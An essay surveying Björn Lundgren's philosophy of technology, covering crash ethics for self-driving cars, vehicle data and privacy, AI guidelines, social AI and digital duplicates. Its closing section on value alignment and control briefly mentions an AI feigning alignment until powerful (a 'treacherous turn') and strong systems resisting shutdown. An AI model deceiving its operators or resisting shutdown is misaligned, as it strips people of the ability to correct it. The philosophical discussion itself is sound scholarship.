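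In the scenarios, everyone knows who will die, whereas a real car can only estimate probabilities, and people's choices between outcomes that are certain don't reliably predict their choices between risks. Most crashes also involve more than two options. Some scenarios require the car to tell an 8-year-old girl from an 80-year-old woman just before impact, which Lundgren regarded as science fiction, though this objection weakens as machine vision improves. The public's preferences may also be bad, and if a majority had racist preferences, carmakers should not follow them.

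Sven Nyholm cited real crashes between 2016 and 2018 as evidence that the ethics of crashing is urgent. Lundgren replies that only some crashes involve a substantial choice, and that good safety requirements would probably save far more people. If the vehicles aren't safe enough to allow, the question of how they should crash hardly arises. This is a good argument about priorities, but crash dilemmas remain, because once the cars are on the road, their software will do something when a crash is unavoidable.

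Lundgren then considers a modest requirement, that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as human-driven ones. This is harder to apply than it seems, because "safe" can mean few accidents or few serious ones. Roundabouts have more accidents than four-way crossings, but most are minor scrapes, while cars at crossings hit each other head-on or from the side. Vision Zero favours roundabouts because their accidents are less serious. Lundgren would extend the policy beyond accidents, since vehicle pollution kills more Americans than crashes do.

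Road tests take a long time to produce enough evidence of safety. If vehicles cause r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is roughly e^(−rn). At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5% after about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving vehicles would have to go that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better would take about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that this would take 500 years of driving, while Daniel Hicks estimated 84 years.

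Lundgren also wants to compare self-driving vehicles with the human-driven cars people could have in the future. Human error causes about 93% of American crashes, according to figures he cites, and intoxication accounts for a third of those errors, speeding for 30% and distraction for 20%. Alcohol locks, speed controls and attention monitors could prevent many of these crashes. He admits that governments may never require such equipment, in which case self-driving vehicles could still be the safer of the realistic options. Waiting could also lead to more deaths over time than introducing self-driving vehicles early.

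According to the PhilPeople abstract of the 2021 overview with Hansson and Belin, people may delay driverless vehicles if they tolerate few accidents by them. Lundgren's stricter comparison could have the same effect, so it makes most sense as a reason to improve human-driven cars now.

*Ethical Machine Decisions and the Input-Selection Problem*, also from 2021, is about what a machine should measure before it acts. Lundgren argues that factual uncertainty needs ethical evaluation. Designers have to decide what the machine ought to do given its technical limits, how much uncertainty is acceptable, and what they may give up to reduce it. Suppose a car's software gives a 90% probability that the object ahead is a plastic bag and a 10% probability that it is a child. Braking hard may cause a collision from behind, but taking another reading uses time. Better sensors would reduce the uncertainty,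 but they might also record more about everyone on the pavement.

### Waymo's crash simulations

Simulations produce evidence faster than road tests. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from an area where Waymo operates its robotaxis and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. When it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, the software avoided every collision. When it replaced the driver who was hit, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. According to Claims Journal (2021), Waymo conceded that such simulations do not prove its vehicles are ready for everything that could cause an accident. A sample of human crashes leaves out situations that people handle well but software might not.

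In *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles* (2024), Lundgren objects to how the researchers selected the crashes. If an alcohol lock would have prevented a crash by stopping a drunk driver from starting the car, that crash does not show that a self-driving vehicle is better than a human-driven car with a lock. Lundgren proposes that researchers consider whether available but not widely used technology would have prevented each crash.

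Waymo now also has a record on public roads, which it compares with human crash rates. This record addresses the doubts about simulation because it includes any crashes that the software causes. Lundgren's criticism still applies, because the human rates come from people driving today's cars. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter standard, a hypothetical human who is always attentive and never tired. This standard comes closer to meeting his criticism, but it still leaves out speed controls and other equipment. To meet it fully, researchers would have to compare self-driving vehicles with human-driven cars that have all this equipment, and they might have to simulate those cars as well.

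The safety researcher Philip Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver as the standard. By that standard, a Waymo that crashed near a school in Santa Monica should be judged by whether it was already going slowly enough for a street full of children and double-parked vehicles, rather than by how fast it reacted. Koopman and Widen add that a lower total risk isn't enough if self-driving vehicles shift risk onto vulnerable people. Hansson's principle covers this concern, which Lundgren's comparison of crash rates leaves out.

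### Who may use the data from vehicles?

Under Hansson's right against risk exposure, which Lundgren had already applied to privacy, a person may be exposed to risk only as part of an equitable system that benefits them. Lundgren's 2020 article on safety instead quoted a condition that total benefits outweigh total risks. Hansson rejects that kind of weighing, which would allow a large gain for some people to justify a serious risk to others who get nothing from it.

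In *On the Limits of the Data Economy*, Lundgren (2025) uses the equitable version to ask who may use the data that self-driving vehicles collect. To drive safely, the vehicles have to record their surroundings, their location and the time. Companies could reuse those recordings for advertising or collect more than safety requires, and states could use the recordings for surveillance. Anyone who held the combined data from many vehicles could follow people around a city and work out who their friends are, whether they have a secret lover, and how often they see a doctor.

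Pedestrians have not consented to being recorded by self-driving vehicles. But a rule requiring consent to being observed would also ban ordinary driving, since drivers have to look at the people around them. A machine that encrypts and later deletes its recordings may protect pedestrians' privacy better than a human driver does. Lundgren therefore treats the recording as a question of risk. Pedestrians can benefit from a transport system that records them for safety, because most of them also travel in it as passengers or depend on it for goods. When a company sells the recordings, however, the company gains while pedestrians bear the risk, so the system is not equitable.

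Lundgren rejects the defence, which a company might offer, that the profits make transport cheaper for everyone. He argues that non-users would probably gain less than others, while the threat to privacy and democracy would be far greater. To solve a crime, the police can have limited access without general surveillance. Opening the data to everyone would not make the system fair either, because people with money and technical skill would be better able to exploit the data and avoid being tracked. Lundgren adds that a utilitarian should reach the same conclusion, given how severe the abuses could be.

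Passengers are a harder case because they can consent, and it seems paternalistic to forbid them to trade their travel history for a cheaper ride. Lundgren concludes that their consent doesn't justify the sharing, because data about oneself also reveals information about other people, and passengers can't consent on their behalf. People who send their DNA to an ancestry company, for example, disclose statistical information about their parents, siblings and children. Michal Kosinski and colleagues built a model that predicted traits such as religion and sexuality from Facebook likes, and such a model uses some people's data to infer facts about others.

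The risks also accumulate. Each disclosure may be harmless, but together the disclosures allow inferences that none would allow alone. As with the chemical, people who consider each small risk separately can miss a large total risk.

Lundgren concludes that companies may collect and use vehicle data only for safety or to meet other ethical demands, even when passengers agree to more. The argument is convincing for detailed travel histories but weaker for an hourly count of the cars that pass a shop. Lundgren answers that analysts can infer sensitive facts from apparently harmless data, but he doesn't show that this is true of every commercial use. People also reveal information about others in ordinary conversation, as when they talk about their childhood and mention their parents, so the case for banning commercial use has to depend on the scale of the collection and the harm it can do.

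### Surveillance capitalism, consent and informational autonomy

Surveillance capitalism is the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. Lundgren published a separate paper on it in 2025, *The Risk of Surveillance Capitalism*, listed in the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's research database. The main worries described in the vehicle paper are that companies can track people across contexts, make it harder for them to stay anonymous, and use what they learn to manipulate them. The paper also describes how a few companies hold most of the information, which gives them power over customers and, in the worst case, threatens democracy.

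Online, companies usually justify this collection by consent. In a short 2020 note, Lundgren argued that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had led people to click through consent requests, and that browser developers should fix the problem. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, *Automated Informed Consent* (2024), which he co-wrote, argues that privacy policies are so long, difficult and numerous that the average user cannot read them all and therefore cannot give informed consent. It proposes automating the process. A user might, for instance, state their preferences once and have software answer each website.

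Automating consent could make it better informed, but it would not help the relatives and strangers about whom the data also reveals information. Even perfectly informed consent may be insufficient, by the reasoning of the vehicle paper. The two proposals are compatible if automated consent is meant for the existing internet economy. In the vehicle paper, Lundgren distinguishes between changing established business practices and deciding how a future transport system should work.

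In May 2026 Lundgren spoke at HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, in reply to Carissa Véliz. According to HLRS's *Privacy is not Power, but what is?*, Véliz argues that privacy should be protected absolutely, because without it people suffer from imbalances of power in politics, the economy and social life. Lundgren replied that protecting privacy alone cannot remove these imbalances, which he attributed to a loss of "informational autonomy", a concept closely related to privacy. The term suggests that control, which Lundgren rejected as a definition of privacy, may still matter in its own right.

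Lundgren also argued that absolute protection of either privacy or informational autonomy would not solve the problem, since the right trade-off depends on the context. Although the strict rule for vehicle data leaves passengers no choice, Lundgren reached it by weighing the risks and benefits of one technology, and the vehicle paper warns that the balance may differ in other sectors. An opponent who accepts this method could still dispute the rule by showing that some commercial use of vehicle data has large benefits and little risk.

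## AI governance, social AI and value alignment

At Utrecht and then Erlangen, Lundgren moved from rules for single technologies to questions about AI in general, including whether ethical guidelines for AI achieve anything.

### Are ethical guidelines useless?

In 2022 Luke Munn published "The uselessness of AI ethics", which attacked the many principles, codes and frameworks for AI that had appeared over the previous five years or so. He complained that principles such as "fairness" and "privacy" are too abstract to guide anyone, that the industry they apply to has a toxic culture, and that nobody enforces them. Lundgren's reply, "In defense of ethical guidelines" (2023), argues that some guidelines already deal with these problems and that Munn had picked the bad ones.

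Most of Lundgren's own examples come from a set of guidelines he wrote with Philip Brey, Kevin Macnish and Mark Ryan for the EU project SHERPA. The set breaks seven broad principles down into more than 70 requirements. The examples show what a good guideline can contain, but are little evidence of how many guidelines are good. Lundgren also cites a survey of 84 AI guidelines, of which 73 mention transparency, 68 justice and fairness, and 47 privacy. Munn could accept those figures, since his complaint is that people who agree on the words disagree about what those words require.

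Lundgren argues that a privacy guideline can work without a settled definition of privacy. It can build on existing law such as the GDPR, or apply whichever conception of privacy is strictest in a given situation. It can also require a company to write a data protection policy, explain it to staff, enforce it and let outsiders see it.

Lundgren argues that a vague principle of fairness can be useful because no single precise measure is right everywhere. Suppose a bank's software labels loan applicants as likely or unlikely to default. In each of two groups, 80% of those labelled likely to default would do so, as would 20% of those labelled unlikely, so the labels mean the same for everyone. But if half of one group would default and only 32% of the other, the software wrongly labels 20% of the reliable borrowers in the first group as likely to default, and about 6% in the second. As long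 as it mislabels any reliable borrowers, the bank can equalise those rates only by letting the labels mean different things in the two groups. A guideline can't remove this conflict, but it can make developers choose a measure and explain the choice. The SHERPA guidelines take this approach to the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and suggest that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explainability in policing.

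Munn asks who decides what is fair. Lundgren answers that developers and the organisations using a system decide, and that they must announce what they decide so that customers can go elsewhere. He admits that this works less well when the available products are similar. The announcement doesn't help the loan applicant at all, since the bank chose the software.

Munn also doubts that anyone can "operationalise" ethical principles, because the tensions between them have to be worked out in the design of a product. Lundgren thinks this asks too much of a guideline, which only has to let people who aren't ethicists tell whether they have met a requirement. How they meet it is up to the engineers. One of his examples requires developers to communicate a system's limitations in a "clear, understandable, and proactive manner". He considers this checkable by a reasonable standard, though two auditors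 could easily disagree. Requirements about procedure are easier to check. An auditor can confirm that a company chose a fairness measure and published it, but the company would pass even if it chose a bad measure.

Lundgren agrees that guidelines are ineffective on their own, and thinks the remedy lies outside them. AI companies could certify their own products, as manufacturers do when they use the CE mark to declare that their products meet EU standards. They could also declare in a legally binding way that they follow a guideline, and would be liable if they broke it.

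Some critics fear that companies use guidelines for "ethics washing", which the Ethics Blog describes as publishing beautiful declarations of principle in the hope of avoiding regulation. Lundgren points out that many guidelines require transparency, audits and accountability, which would expose a company that was only pretending. But a company that adopts a guideline for show can ignore those requirements too, unless a law or a contract binds it to them. The same is true of the SHERPA requirement that companies build an ethical culture, which Lundgren concedes is no "silver bullet".

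Lundgren's criticism of Munn's alternative is stronger. Munn proposes focusing on "AI justice" and consulting the groups that AI harms most but that rarely have a say, such as children and migrants. Lundgren says Munn is "knocking on open doors", since many guidelines already ask for this.

The same system can be harmless in a democracy and dangerous under an oppressive regime. For some applications, such as contact tracing, Lundgren would design the protections for the most demanding context. This could make them too strict elsewhere, so he adds that they must leave room for the technology's benefits. *On the Need for a Global AI Ethics* (2024), which PhilPeople lists among his papers, addresses the wider issue that AI affects countries differently while AI ethics is often too local.

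### Concepts under pressure from technology

A guideline also depends on its words continuing to fit the world. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, a chapter Lundgren co-wrote with Hopster, Brey and others, distinguishes three ways in which concepts can fail.

In a conceptual gap, people have no concept for something new. Mechanical ventilators, for example, kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, so doctors had to introduce the concept of brain death to describe their condition. In an overlap, two incompatible concepts seem to apply. The *Introduction* (2023) to the same book asks whether a robot that looks and acts like a human is a person or just an inert machine. In a misalignment, a concept still applies but no longer matches people's values. Lundgren's earlier work on anonymity contains a good candidate: someone who keeps quiet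 on a forum because software could identify him is still anonymous in the ordinary sense, but that sense doesn't cover what he has lost.

*What is conceptual disruption?* defines conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of concepts, and rejects the view that it consists in uncertainty about how to apply a concept. The case of the man on the forum supports this criticism, because nobody is unsure whether he is anonymous.

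In the 2024 paper on stable concepts, Lundgren argued that philosophers can design concepts to avoid disruption, counterexamples and moral criticism, as well as respond to disruption by repairing concepts one at a time. Lundgren and Möller's Appropriate Access definition of secure information shows how this might work. It requires only that each agent have just the appropriate access, so new technology changes what a company has to do to be secure without changing what "secure" means. A definition that named a particular kind of encryption would fail as soon as someone broke that encryption.

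However, a definition is stable only if the meanings of its words are. If an AI assistant can read and delete a company's files, the company has to know whether the assistant counts as an agent whose access matters, and "agent" is one of the concepts that AI has made less clear. Lundgren could reply that "agent" can be defined broadly enough to include such systems, but then someone has to decide whether to include each new kind of system that appears.

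### Adding social disruption to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI by risk. It bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, and requires little of most other systems. In *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2025), Samuela Marchiori, Hopster, Lundgren and five colleagues support this approach but argue that neither the Act nor legal regulation in general is enough to govern AI. They would keep risk-based impact assessments and also consider how AI disrupts the society in which people build and use it.

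An invented example shows what this could add. A chatbot that helps people write letters of condolence endangers nobody, so a risk assessment would find little wrong with it. But an assessor who looks at one letter at a time would miss that, if most people used such a chatbot, a thoughtful letter would no longer show that its writer had made an effort, and the custom might lose its point.

The gap in the Act is narrower than this suggests, because the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models cover serious negative effects on society as a whole. Those rules are still about harm, however, and the decline of condolence letters isn't obviously a harm, since people might find other ways to show sympathy.

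The proposal is also vague here. According to the *Introduction*, socially disruptive technologies "challenge existing institutions, social practices, beliefs and conceptual categories", which almost any widely used technology does to some extent. An assessor would need a threshold, and Lundgren's own work on very small risks shows how hard it is to justify one. The assessor would also have to tell good disruption from bad. The contraceptive pill upset norms about sex, work and family, and many people are glad that it did. A risk class determines a company's duties, but a finding that a product is disruptive doesn't settle whether anyone should prevent, slow or welcome the change.

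Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren returned to the definition in their 2026 paper *Defining Socially Disruptive Technologies and Reframing the Ethical Challenges They Pose* (title as given by PAIR).

### Should AI take over social jobs?

Social AI systems, including robots, may come to outperform people in some jobs that consist largely of dealing with others. Lundgren (2025) argues in *How Social Should AI Be?* that even then, they should almost never replace the people who do those jobs.

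He gives three sets of pro tanto reasons against social AI, meaning reasons that stronger ones can outweigh. He then considers three situations in which they might be outweighed, and concludes that using social AI is justified only in "a very circumscribed set of cases". Even then, he argues, social AI should have limited social and informational capabilities and comply with certain social codes.

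The argument's structure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the system. Better performance alone is not enough, so an employer who replaces a receptionist with a faster machine would still have to show that the case is one of the exceptions.

Other philosophers disagree about how strong the objections to social AI are. People readily treat machines as if they had human qualities. *Social Robots and Society* explains that some researchers consider this a mistake that can lead to deception, while others think it can be useful or fitting. According to Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, Robert Sparrow argues that digital companions offer lonely people, particularly older ones, only an illusion of social contact and could leave them more isolated.

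A restrictive view of social AI is hardest to defend when no human is available. Suppose a nursing home can't find enough night staff, and a resident who wakes up frightened can either talk to a machine or lie awake alone. The machine seems better for her that night. But if it works well, the home has less reason to keep looking for staff, and the emergency measure may become permanent. A defender of social AI can answer that the resident shouldn't have to suffer to keep up the pressure on the home's recruiters or the government.

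Limits on what the robot can do would address some of the objections. A robot that helps the resident out of bed needs information about her bad hip, but not a record of her quarrel with her daughter. Lundgren's rule for data from self-driving vehicles has the same effect. Limits on social capabilities are harder to defend in this case. If the resident calms down only when the robot chats warmly with her, the reason for using it is also a reason to let it be more social.

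### Do digital duplicates make people less valuable?

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "digital duplicates" for systems that imitate a particular person, such as a language model trained further on someone's writing until it sounds like them. *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* argues that such duplicates let people overcome their individual scarcity, but that this has a drawback. Many ethicists think that scarcity adds to the value of a life, or of parts of a life, so a person with duplicates may be less valuable. Danaher and Nyholm consider this a plausible prima facie case, meaning one that holds unless someone finds a good reason against it.

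Lundgren (2024) replied in *There is No Scarcity Problem* that the thesis has no support. He wrote that if it were true, it would be among the most important insights in the ethics of technology, because duplicating people is so easy.

The argument depends on the premises that scarcity makes a person more valuable and that duplicates make the person less scarce. Both are open to doubt. Scarcity raises the price of diamonds, but few people think identical twins matter less than other children. And a partial duplicate may leave the person as scarce as before. If a professor's chatbot answers students' questions, the professor's answers become more plentiful, but there is still only one professor.

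Danaher and Nyholm could be right that duplicates reduce a person's usefulness to others, or at least their bargaining power. In the example, a university might pay less for a professor whose explanations are available for free. But it would take a further argument to show that the professor becomes less valuable as a person.

Nyholm's reply, *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (November 2024), describes the original question as how duplicates "might be seen as affecting" the value of people, both as unique individuals and as scarce resources. The distinction is useful because the professor becomes less scarce as a resource but remains unique as an individual. The wording "might be seen as" also suggests a more modest thesis than the one Lundgren thought so important. If the thesis is about how people may come to see one another, evidence that they had started to treat someone with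 a duplicate as replaceable would support it, even if they were wrong to do so.

The reply also answered *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Mann and colleagues, 2024), which shifted attention to relationships. Its co-authors include Savulescu, Lundgren's opponent on the right to privacy. A friend's time and attention are valuable partly because the friend can't give them to everyone, so scarcity seems more likely to affect their value than the value of the person. Lange's *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity* extends the idea to groups, which can have trouble maintaining their size, cohesion and function.

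### Can alignment replace control?

Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. It is often proposed as a way to solve the control problem, on the grounds that a system that shares people's goals has no reason to resist them. In October 2023 Lundgren gave a talk at Utrecht's Ethics Institute titled *Can Value Alignment Solve the Control Problem for AI?* A later paper, *No Value Alignment Without Control*, makes a closely related claim in its title, that alignment requires control. PAIR lists the paper as forthcoming in the journal *AI and Ethics*.

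Other authors have given reasons to separate alignment from control. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) compares people under a well-meaning AI to babies with loving parents. The babies are much better off than they would be alone, but they are not in control. Even complete alignment could therefore leave people without control.

Lundgren's title makes the converse claim, that alignment requires control, and there are practical reasons to accept it. Suppose engineers build a care robot to keep a patient safe, and it never lets her leave the house. They have specified the wrong goal, and unless they can stop and correct the robot, it will stay misaligned. A system that starts out aligned may also drift. *On Controllability of AI* points out that two systems that share their values perfectly at one time need not do so later. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*,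 mention the worry that an AI might take a "treacherous turn" and act against its operators' interests. If a system can pretend to be aligned until it is powerful enough to stop pretending, people need some control over it while they find out whether it is aligned.

In *A Fallibilist Approach to AI Value Alignment*, Van de Poel (2025) argues against trying to avoid corrections by building systems that track people's values in real time. His reason is that people are uncertain which goals are appropriate, and a system that pursues the wrong ones efficiently can do harm. For example, the robot might lock the door because it detects that the patient's family worries whenever she goes out.

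However, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a trade-off between alignment and "variety", the range of responses a system can give when something unexpected happens. Enforcing alignment usually narrows that range. If the engineers forbid the robot to open the front door, it can't help the patient escape from a fire. Too many restrictions can thus reduce people's control over their higher-level goals, so the balance may need constant adjustment.

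The most direct opposition comes from *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), which treats control problems as a type of alignment problem. On this view, alignment comes first because even a narrow AI system, such as a loan program that discriminates, can be misaligned. Control becomes a problem only with much stronger systems, which might resist being switched off.

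This conflicts less with Lundgren's title than it seems to. If every control problem is also an alignment problem, then solving alignment completely requires solving control, as the title implies. How the two are connected remains in dispute. Lundgren's opponents can say that getting the values right will lead to control, while the care robot example suggests that people need control to get the values right.

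Whether Lundgren's title is true depends partly on how alignment is defined. Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, includes both avoiding a "loss of control" scenario and gaining the main benefits of superintelligent AI. This makes Lundgren's title close to true by definition. If alignment means only that a system acts on the right values, a benevolent AI that nobody can overrule would count as aligned, and the title would be false. The title could still be defended by arguing that people value governing themselves, so a system that took this away would not fit their values.

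It also matters who controls an AI system. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the right question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". A surveillance system that obeys a dictator perfectly is under control, but it is aligned only with the dictator's values. Even if alignment requires control, the people whose values are at stake also need a say in who exercises it.
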